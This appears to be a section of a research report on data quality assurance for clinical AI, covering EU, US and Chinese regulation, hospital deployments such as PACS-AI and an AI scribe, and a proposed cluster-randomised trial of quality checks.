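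The ISO/IEC 5259 series, a set of voluntary standards published by the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers data quality for machine learning in any industry. Its parts cover terms, quality measures, management requirements, data preparation and governance. A manufacturer could use the quality measures to fill in the criteria that the medical specification leaves open, but a standard written for every industry can't specify how many missing lactate results a sepsis model can tolerate.

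Regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued its own version in January 2025. The principles recommend data that represent the intended patients, separate training and test sets, sound reference standards and monitoring after launch. They are short and have no legal force, but they give regulators in many countries a shared set of questions to ask manufacturers.

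### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that an AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. That covers the vast majority of such devices, and only some low-risk ones that manufacturers certify themselves may be excluded.

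Article 10 of the Act contains the data requirements. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, quotes the central rule that training, validation and test data must suit their purpose and be "sufficiently representative". Developers must also keep errors and gaps out of the data "to the best extent possible". The European Commission's 2021 proposal lacked this qualification, and no hospital dataset could have met that requirement. The summary on the Commission's *Article 10* page still omits the qualification, so a manufacturer who reads only the summary will think the rule is stricter than it is.

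Other parts of the article, which activeMind.legal reproduces, address failures described earlier. Developers have to state their assumptions about what the data measure. The developers of the software that used medical costs to find patients in need of support would have had to state that they were using cost as a measure of need, and a reviewer could have questioned that assumption. Developers also have to look for gaps in the data and for harmful biases, particularly where a system's outputs influence later inputs. The appliedAI Institute's *Data Governance* notes that the article lists required practices but does not fully define data governance.

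The Act also gives duties to the organisations that use a system. As far as a hospital controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and inform the manufacturer. These duties come closer than any other text discussed here to the arrangement that the hospital with the new analyser needs. The hospital must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months would be too short for a model that predicts death within a year, because the hospital could delete the predictions before it knew the outcomes.

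None of these rules applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them without changing the central rule on data.

| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that need an outside assessment, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
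| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without such a change |

A manufacturer that launches a device in July 2028 can therefore keep selling it without showing that its training data meet Article 10, until the device's design changes significantly or the 2030 deadline applies. It isn't obvious whether routine retraining would count as such a change.

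Late standards were one reason for the delay. A manufacturer that follows a "harmonised" European standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Until a data standard appears, each manufacturer has to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" means.

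The amendment adds fines for breaching an existing duty between manufacturers and their suppliers. A manufacturer and the companies that supply it with models, tools, services or components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the manufacturer needs. The list of supplies does not name datasets, though a dataset might count as a component. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt.

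A new Article 4a lets hospitals as well as manufacturers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Nobody else may receive the data, and the organisation must delete them once it has corrected the bias. These limits protect patients' privacy but make faults harder to trace. For example, a hospital that found its model missed more deaths among patients with dark skin could tell the manufacturer about the result but could not use Article 4a to send the records. Once the hospital had deleted the data, later investigators could not repeat the check on them.

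The amendment's definition of a safety component also excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of quality control, unless its failure would endanger health. An image-quality check like those in eye screening would probably still count as a safety component if it were part of a larger device, because accepting a bad photograph can lead to a missed disease.

The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. The industry association MedTech Europe wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone, but lawmakers refused (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate reform of device law that would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. The European Parliament is due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los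 reglamentos* (2026).

Germany's association of testing bodies warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the Act altogether. By contrast, Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the July amendment allowed more time but left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. Neither manufacturers nor testing bodies are neutral, because manufacturers would save money under lighter rules and testing bodies earn money from assessments.

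The important question for data quality is whether device law would take over the requirements of Article 10. Current device law requires manufacturers to run a quality management system and monitor their products, but it has no comparable rules for training data. The July amendment allows the Commission to limit the AI Act's requirements only where other product law gives equivalent protection, and sets a deadline of 2 August 2027 for these decisions. If the reform of device law did not require equivalent protection, the data requirements could disappear before they had ever applied to a device.

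### The United States

The FDA published draft guidance on the whole life cycle of AI devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers explain in their applications how they collected, cleaned, labelled and stored their data, how they kept test data separate, and how they will monitor the device. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final, but reviewers are likely to question a company that ignores it.

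The rules on planned changes have more force because they are based on a law of December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, and the FDA reviews both together. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

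For a model that a manufacturer retrains every few months, the plan would state which new data the manufacturer will use, how it will check them and what score the new version has to reach. The manufacturer has to meet these acceptance criteria to avoid a new application. But the criteria are only as good as the test. In the earlier worked example, the developers retrained a model on records of patients that the model itself had flagged. A plan that required only 90% sensitivity on recorded cases would have let them release the new version, although its true sensitivity had fallen to 58%.

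The FDA regulates manufacturers, not how hospitals store and convert their records. A change control plan could cover retraining a model after a laboratory switches analysers, but it would not require the laboratory to tell anyone about the switch.

### China's policies on medical quality

China has national policies on using information technology and AI to manage medical quality. *Quantitative analysis of medical quality intelligent management policies in China* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scored 22 of them, issued between 2016 and 2025. It used 27 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a policy names the departments responsible or describes a timetable. The questions were in nine groups of three, and each group gave a score from 0 to 1.

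The average total was 6.29 out of 9, which the researchers rated "excellent". Data support had the lowest average of the nine groups, at 0.45.

| Does the policy cover this? | Policies, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Requirements for data platforms | 8 |
| The scope and process of data sharing between institutions or regions | 8 |
| Data security, such as encryption or privacy protection | 14 |
| Standards, security or quality of health data | 13 |

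Seven policies scored zero for data support, but some had little reason to mention it. One, for example, is a list of quality indicators for six medical specialties. A yes means only that a policy mentions a subject, so a vague sentence counts as much as a detailed rule. The study therefore shows roughly what the policies cover, but not whether hospitals comply. Still, if most of the policies that depend on data from many hospitals don't say how those hospitals should share the data, that is a gap.

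These policies concern the management of medical care, and China has separate rules for AI devices. The IEC specification mentions a 2022 Chinese industry standard for evaluating data quality, and guidelines from the Chinese device regulator on how manufacturers should collect, curate and annotate data. The low score for data support therefore does not assess Chinese regulation of AI devices.

Zhang and colleagues propose a framework for the whole data life cycle. It would require every policy on intelligent quality control to cover data standards, sharing, security and quality. A national platform would record who shared which data, when and for what purpose, and warn the authorities about improper use.

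### Proposals from researchers and hospitals

STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, published 29 recommendations in 2024 after consulting more than 350 people from 58 countries. Under these recommendations, dataset creators should document which groups are present, which are missing and how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity. Dataset users should compare a model's performance across groups and report the limits. The recommendations would have helped anyone training a model on oximeter readings, but only if the dataset included skin tone. They do not specify how many patients from each group a dataset needs.

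FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline published in 2025 by 117 experts from 50 countries, covers the life of a medical AI tool from design to monitoring. Its 30 recommendations include quality control of the data that go into a tool, logs of its use, regular audits and clear governance. The National Academy of Medicine's code of conduct, which takes a similar view of the life cycle, recommends a trial run on real data in a test environment before a tool goes live, and a plan for removing tools that no longer work or that nobody needs. Both are voluntary, and a hospital would have to turn their advice into its own procedures.

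A third proposal, made in 2023 by researchers at Mayo Clinic and Duke University, is that health systems adopt quality management systems for AI like those of device manufacturers. Such a system sets out responsibilities, procedures and records for an organisation's work. Hospital laboratories usually have one already, and they compare a new analyser with the old one before using it for patients. Extending the system to AI could be as simple as also sending that comparison to the owners of any models that use the laboratory's results. This is probably the easiest way to close the gap in the creatinine example, because the laboratory has already done the measurement.

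### Which stages the texts leave thin

| Text | Does it bind? | Covers best | Covers thinly |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC specification | No | Collection, labelling, analysis | Live data, duties of hospitals |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | No | Measuring and managing data quality | Clinical use and feedback |
| Good machine learning practice | No | Analysis, monitoring | Storage and conversion |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for medical devices from August 2028 | Collection to live use | Conversion, effects of one model on another |
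| FDA life-cycle guidance | No | Collection to monitoring | Data handling inside hospitals |
| FDA change control plans | Yes, once authorised | Retraining and updates | Outcomes that the model has changed |
| China's 22 policies | Some do; others are plans or guidance | Security of health data | Sharing, training data for AI |
| STANDING Together | No | Collection, analysis by group | Storage, live data |
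| FUTURE-AI | No | All stages, in outline | Specific tests and limits |
| National Academy of Medicine | No | All stages, in outline | Specific tests and limits |

Most of the texts cover storage, but mainly as a matter of security and access. The National Academy of Medicine, for example, recommends secure transfer, access controls and an assessment of data integrity. These measures would not catch a database that relabels old results with a new unit or attaches a result to the wrong patient. The texts give far less prominence to tests that find these faults, such as tracing a sample of results back to the hospital's records. This may be partly because a hospital usually converts the data, whereas most of the texts address manufacturers.

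The AI Act's written agreements, which cover what suppliers owe a manufacturer, are the strongest provision for handovers between organisations. The IEC specification can also help data suppliers if a contract refers to it. Neither clearly obliges a hospital that supplies training data to explain its local habits, such as a clinic's practice of recording a diagnosis only for billable visits.

Data that a model has altered receive the least attention. The AI Act requires developers to consider outputs that influence later inputs, but only as a source of bias in their own systems. It does not address the damage that one team's model can do to another's, as in Vaid and colleagues' simulations. The Act requires each system to keep logs, but it does not clearly give the next developer who needs those logs a right to see them.

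### Objections

Critics worry that such standards produce paperwork without measurement. The IEC specification is open to this objection because a manufacturer can set undemanding criteria and document that it met them. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, note that few evaluation methods examine both how a system was built and what it does.

Kim and colleagues propose that outsiders examine both. Their method has a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each of those people, a rubric of good practice and a template for the final report. They tried it on a tool that tags business documents and another that allocates housing help, and interviewed six experts. The early results were positive, but neither tool was medical, and they did not test whether a better process leads to better outcomes.

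Measurement without paperwork can reveal a problem but often not its cause. Measurement and paperwork are both useful if the records contain results. For example, a record that the laboratory compared 200 samples and found a difference of 10% helps the owner of the creatinine model, unlike a record that the laboratory followed its procedure.

Staff time is a more serious objection for small hospitals, because much of the work does not depend on the number of patients. If the checks on one tool take 100 hours a year, that is 36 seconds for each patient in a hospital with 10,000 patients a year, and less than 2 seconds in one with 200,000. Ten tools would take 1,000 hours, more than half of a full-time post. Small hospitals also have fewer patient outcomes to analyse, so their checks are less likely to detect a problem.

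The European Union amendment lets smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size. This helps companies that make AI systems more than small hospitals that only use them. Hospitals with the same record software could share the checks on conversion code and pool their outcome data. Each hospital would still need to do some work locally, such as choosing the alert threshold for a sepsis model.

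Critics also object that the texts contain almost no numerical thresholds, so two reviewers can reach opposite verdicts on the same dataset. The usual reply is that a single threshold would be too strict for some tools and too lax for others, and the METRIC team has expressed similar doubts.

The Chinese proposal by Zhang and colleagues shows how a common score can hide inaccurate data. Regional platforms would score each institution's data every quarter, with integrity and accuracy each counting for half. An institution that scores below 80 would have a month to improve or face restricted access to the national quality control platform. If integrity means that nothing is missing, a hospital with complete records but only 60% accuracy would score 80 and keep its access. Staff could even raise their hospital's score by filling every gap with a guess.

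A better compromise would be for manufacturers to set their own limits for each use but publish them, with their reasons and results. The IEC specification already requires manufacturers to document their criteria and results, but not to publish them. If hospitals could see that one company allows 2% of labels to be wrong and another allows 15%, they could ask why before buying either product.

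## What tests of quality assurance in working systems have shown

Some hospitals and companies already run quality assurance like that described in the standards, and a few have published figures. Most of these figures show that staff can do the checks during ordinary work. There is much less evidence on how many errors the checks prevent.

### Quality rules in a cancer database

EuCanImage is a European project that aims to gather more than 20,000 cancer cases for AI research. *New implementation of data standards for AI in oncology* (García-Lezana, Bobowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project handles the clinical data that accompany the scans. The data come from six university hospitals in five countries, from national registries and from two Dutch research institutions.

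The project began with seven medical questions, such as whether a rectal cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. Groups of doctors met every two weeks for a year and a half to decide which facts each question required, and settled on 8 to 39 per question. They ranked these facts as minimal, mandatory or recommended. The minimal set includes the pathology result that serves as the label.

Hospitals type or upload their data into REDCap, software for building research forms, which applies the same rules to both routes. The team then gives the data a score. Its published example works like this:

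| Check | Passed | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal facts present | 16 of 18 | 50 | 44.4 |
| Mandatory facts present | 32 of 35 | 10 | 9.1 |
| Length of entry | 10 of 11 | 10 | 9.1 |
| Type of data | 40 of 40 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Permitted value | 52 of 55 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Plausible range | 3 of 4 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Total | 153 of 163 | 100 | 89.6 |

The team plans to use such scores to filter records before training, but a record can score high while missing essential data. If the counts describe one patient's record, and its only fault is a missing pathology result, the record fails one of the 18 minimal checks and loses 50/18, or 2.8 points. It would still score 97 without a label. Developers therefore need some checks that reject a record whatever its total.

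None of the six checks compares an entry with the patient's original record, so a wrong but permitted tumour type gets a full score. The conversion to FHIR, the project's exchange format, can also mislead later users. Hospitals supply lengths of time instead of dates to protect privacy, but FHIR accepts only dates for medicines. The team therefore starts each treatment on an invented date, counting from 1 January 1970. This preserves the length of the treatment, but anyone who misses the documentation could conclude that the patient had chemotherapy in 1970.

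EuCanImage has shown that hospitals with very different records can deliver data in one format. García-Lezana and colleagues don't report the share of real records that failed, and they didn't train a model with and without the filter. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated their data models for AI development. Comparing the entries with independently collected trial data, as the Lyon cancer hospital did for CONSORE, would at least show how many are correct.

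### Ratings and audits in Montreal

PACS-AI, which covers later stages, is an open-source platform that runs imaging models inside a hospital's network, shows the results in the image viewer and records clinicians' feedback on them. In *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026), the developers report installations at six Canadian sites. Four of these mainly analyse old images, and most of the operating figures come from the Montreal Heart Institute.

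Three models there read coronary angiograms, which are X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the platform created 607 jobs for these models and completed 515. The other 92 failed because the study contained no images of the type the model needed. In each case, the software did not run the model and recorded the reason. This input check is useful, but missing images are much easier to detect than poor-quality ones.

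Clinicians can rate any result, and a negative rating opens a fixed list of reasons. Over 13 weeks they gave 638 ratings, 498 (78.1%) of them positive.

| Reason for a negative rating | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Missed a clinically relevant finding | 41 |
| Disagreement over a measurement | 33 |
| Unclear or wordy text | 24 |
| Wrong images or wrong side of the body | 19 |
| Too slow | 14 |
| Other | 9 |

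Fixed reasons for complaints help staff send each one to the right person. An engineer can look into the 19 cases with the wrong images or side, while the 41 missed findings need a doctor and the model's developers. The 78.1% approval rate does not measure accuracy. The ratings cover only 14.9% of the reports, and Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians look more often at flagged and disputed cases. Approval rose over the 13 weeks, but a change in who gave ratings, or on which cases, could also explain the rise.

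An audit of the platform's models found faults before any clinician saw the results. Some models lacked files they needed to run, and the documentation for one named the wrong type of image. The team also found that different versions of PyTorch, a common machine learning library, processed images differently and gave inconsistent results. The team now ships each model with ten test exams, and each new site has to reproduce the known predictions for them. Ten exams will reveal a difference that affects every image, but if a difference affects only 1 image in 100, there is only about a 10% chance that the test exams will include an affected image.

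Other parts of PACS-AI are still design claims. The developers describe software that keeps recalculating each model's performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and imaging protocol. If a gap between groups breaches the limit, the model returns to silent testing, in which it runs on live data but staff don't see its output. If that doesn't resolve the problem, the site goes back to an earlier version of the model. The paper reports no breach, so it doesn't show whether or how quickly this process would work.

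Small groups would be hard to monitor this way. A group that makes up 5% of patients would have received about 32 of the 638 ratings, seven of them negative. The choice of groups matters too. DeepRV, the model that grades the right side of the heart, had an AUROC of 0.83 in a prospective test on 82 patients. But the paper's supplement gives an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, for heart attacks caused by a blocked right coronary artery. Patients with these heart attacks aren't among the groups listed for recalculation.

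### An AI scribe before and after its repairs

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compares Hyperscribe, an AI scribe made by Canvas Medical, across different periods. It describes how the company collects complaints, repairs the software and tests each new version on 823 cases before release. Twenty clinicians wrote the scoring criteria for those cases.

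Users sent 107 comments over three months. Error reports made up 78.6% of the comments in September and 30.0% in December. One clinician complained that a note had attributed the psychiatric problems of a patient's father to the patient. The team traced this to vague instructions about who was speaking. They rewrote the instructions and switched to another speech recognition service, after which such complaints fell.

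These percentages are shares of comments, not of notes, so the fall could also mean that users reported fewer of the errors they saw.

In the test on the 823 cases, however, the first four versions, which differed in their instructions and data formats, had median scores between 83.3% and 84.0%. The fifth used newer language models from the suppliers and scored 94.7%. Shah and colleagues conclude that better underlying models contributed more than their own changes to instructions and formats. The testing was still useful because it let the company measure the new models before doctors used them.

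Building the test took 919 hours of clinicians' time, and each version required about $3,600 of computing. The clinicians found treatment plans especially hard to turn into scoring criteria, so the test may be weakest at assessing these plans, where a mistake could do the most harm.

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes checks on a tool that searches and summarises patients' records. Clinicians could write reusable instructions for it. They used 752 of these instructions 15,322 times, but only two of the instructions completed the central review required for use across the organisation. Software logged every use with its response, citations and feedback, so that staff could sample the results and find which users a defect had affected. The study recommends more review for instructions that more people use. It followed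 the tool for only 29 days after everyone gained access, which is too short to judge how well the checks work when the records change gradually.

### Silent trials and monitoring after launch

Few studies follow models beyond development. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) includes only 18 of the 1,214 records found in four databases searched up to February 2026. Some of the 18 were laboratory studies or studies of how organisations prepare for AI.

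A silent trial found that a kidney imaging model did much worse on younger children. No doctor had yet relied on the model. Schinkel and colleagues monitored a model live while hiding its output from clinicians. They also tracked contamination rates, admissions and the mix of patients, and the model's performance stayed stable.

A silent trial can't show how staff will react to a model's output. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) therefore argues that success in a silent trial isn't enough to justify switching the model on. It proposes acceptance criteria, named owners and a way to return to the previous arrangement at each step.

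Monitoring after launch can find faults that staff can act on, and it has sometimes led to repairs. According to El Arab and colleagues, Rohren and colleagues linked changes in false alarms to the make of scanner and to flaws in the images. Thomas and colleagues looked for disease the software had missed by having consultants read cases a second time and by tracking patients who came back. Cook and colleagues tracked failures in sending images to a model, changed the rules for sending them and described replacing a model. But El Arab and colleagues found little direct evidence of how organisations adapt and retire models in routine care.

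Preparation for monitoring also tends to come late. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service. When the tools went live or began their pilots, the paperwork on data protection and purchasing was more complete than local validation, staff readiness, monitoring plans and stop rules. The study covered only two deployments and did not test whether different assessors would agree, so it is weak evidence of a wider pattern.

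### How many organisations keep checking

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review with an emphasis on the United States, reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not assess their AI for accuracy and 51.4% had no protocol for assessing bias. These figures don't show how good the other hospitals' checks were, because a hospital that tested a model once on 50 patients could count as having assessed it.

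*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a manufacturer's plan for surveillance after launch. A hospital can monitor a tool without such a plan, but it may then have to decide for itself what to measure and what limits to set.

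The interviews in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* help explain why checking is so patchy. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju spoke to 21 people, mostly in the United States: ten specialists in clinical information systems, five in law or ethics, three computer scientists and three clinicians. Nearly all knew that models can deteriorate, but none described a structured, well-funded plan for maintaining them, even at large academic centres. One medical information officer recalled that about five years earlier nobody had monitored anything, and that the first improvement was a yearly check.

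A computer scientist described a laboratory system that had produced wrong results for six months. Staff found out only because a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. Data from such a system could supply many models. A named person responsible for the data, who compared results from month to month, might have caught the fault much sooner.

Owens and colleagues suggest that ignorance can benefit institutions, because they are not always liable for harm they say they didn't know about. Interviewees also described a fear of being "left behind" if they slowed down. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence comes from what interviewees said about their field, not from an examination of hospitals' decisions. All the interviewees did some academic research, and the team found them through personal contacts, academic websites and referrals, so the study can't show how common the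 problem is.

In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) calls a similar gap an "accountability vacuum" and proposes a framework that covers monitoring, incident investigation and patient redress. Agyei bases the framework on known failures, including the Epic sepsis model and the Thai eye clinics, but does not test it.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) cites a review of clinical AI deployments in 12 studies, none of which reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. The article doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how it chose the studies or what it counted as formal. The studies may also have left out arrangements that existed. Even if the 12 were a random sample and their reports were complete, zero out of 12 would be compatible with a true rate of formal oversight as high as 22%. Clinician ratings in Montreal and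 second readings by consultants show that some oversight continues after launch, so the article's claim that it vanishes is too strong.

Health systems could do some of this work centrally, but *International qualitative case studies of system-level approaches* found that coordinated national or regional evaluation was limited. The exception was Catalonia, which offers evaluation as a service to care teams and intends to monitor tools throughout their use, though its arrangements are still at an early stage.

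### Why outcome trials do not settle the matter

Trials that measure patients' health are the best evidence that an AI tool helps, but few exist. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had tested only three on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission.

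Breast screening has some of the strongest trial evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening by radiologists with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were 12% less common with AI, though chance could explain that difference.

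The trial shows that a whole screening pathway of machines, image checks, software and radiologists can work. It doesn't show how much the quality control contributed, because the trial did not vary it. The 6.7-point gain might have been as large with fewer checks, or might have disappeared without them. Finding out would have required a third group with the same AI but different quality control. The CONCERN trial of an early warning system has the same limitation.

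A successful trial also provides little evidence about performance after a later change, such as a new X-ray machine, when checks would be most valuable.

### The comparisons that exist

Most research on monitoring doesn't compare organisations that monitor with organisations that don't. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* reviewed 39 sources, a third of them opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third simulations. El Arab and colleagues found that trials of monitoring systems and of responses to their alarms were "largely absent".

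Each available comparison covers part of the chain from data collection to clinical feedback. Hyperscribe's figures compare different periods, but its suppliers' models also improved during the project. The Toronto study compared a model that developers updated after alarms with one they left unchanged, but it used past records. Hospital surveys count who performs checks but do not link the answers to errors or patients' health. Simply comparing hospitals with and without checks would be misleading, because hospitals that can afford a monitoring team probably also have better laboratories and more staff.

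*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, urges researchers to produce evidence on how to do monitoring, rather than only argue that it is desirable. A randomised trial could provide such evidence.

### A trial of the checks themselves

A trial of quality assurance should randomise hospitals rather than patients. All patients in a hospital share its laboratory feed, conversion code and staff, so a repair made for one patient would also help other patients. Every hospital would use the same AI tool, and half would keep their usual arrangements. The others would add a named owner for each handover, acceptance criteria for new data, a log that links each prediction to its inputs, regular tests of a random sample of unflagged patients, and a rule for when to stop using the tool.

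The main outcome could be the share of predictions in which a data error changed the decision. Independent auditors would draw a random sample of predictions at every hospital and trace the inputs back to the laboratory machine, the scanner or the bedside chart. They would correct any error they found, run the model again, and count the error if the new prediction fell on the other side of the threshold for action. The auditors shouldn't know which hospitals had the extra checks. Hospitals' own error reports would be a poor substitute, because the count rises when staff report errors more thoroughly.

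This measure doesn't require waiting for patients' outcomes. *Validation is not enough* notes that confirmed sepsis diagnoses, for example, typically take days to weeks to reach the record. But the measure would miss errors that the model learned from bad labels, so the trial should also count the cases of disease found among the randomly tested patients. Auditors would have to arrange the same tests in both groups.

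Deaths would be a poor main outcome for a trial of data checks because data errors rarely kill. Suppose the checks stop errors from changing decisions for 2,000 of 100,000 patients, and 100 of those 2,000 have the disease. If the errors would have hidden the disease in half of these 100, and a tenth of that half would have died from the delay, the checks save five lives. If 2,000 of the 100,000 patients die anyway, no trial of realistic size would detect the difference. Those five lives would still matter, so the trial has to measure the errors that lead to such deaths.

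The number of hospitals would be the main difficulty. Suppose data errors change 4% of decisions in ordinary hospitals and 2% in those with the extra checks. If errors were independent, about 1,140 audited predictions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But one broken feed affects many patients at the same hospital. With 300 audited predictions per hospital, the required sample grows by a factor of

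1 + (300 − 1) × ρ,

where ρ measures how alike predictions from the same hospital are. If ρ is 0.05, the factor is about 16, and the trial needs about 61 hospitals in each group. Auditing 1,000 predictions per hospital would reduce this only to 59, so recruiting another hospital is worth far more than auditing more predictions at the same ones.

A stepped-wedge trial, one of the designs that *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* suggests for testing AI in clinical workflows, could need fewer hospitals. All of them start with their usual arrangements and adopt the checks in a random order. Researchers can then compare each hospital with its own earlier results, and hospitals may be more willing to join because all of them eventually get the checks. Something else could also improve during the rollout, as the language models behind Hyperscribe did, so researchers would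 need to fix the model version or compare hospitals with and without the checks in the same month.

The trial should also record staff hours, false alarms and the days on which a hospital switched off a model that was working properly, since these are the drawbacks of the checks. To measure how quickly hospitals notice a fault, researchers could plant errors, such as creatinine results that are 10% too high, in a copy of the live data that doctors never see. People who had no part in designing the checks should choose these errors, because designers tend to test for the faults they had in mind.
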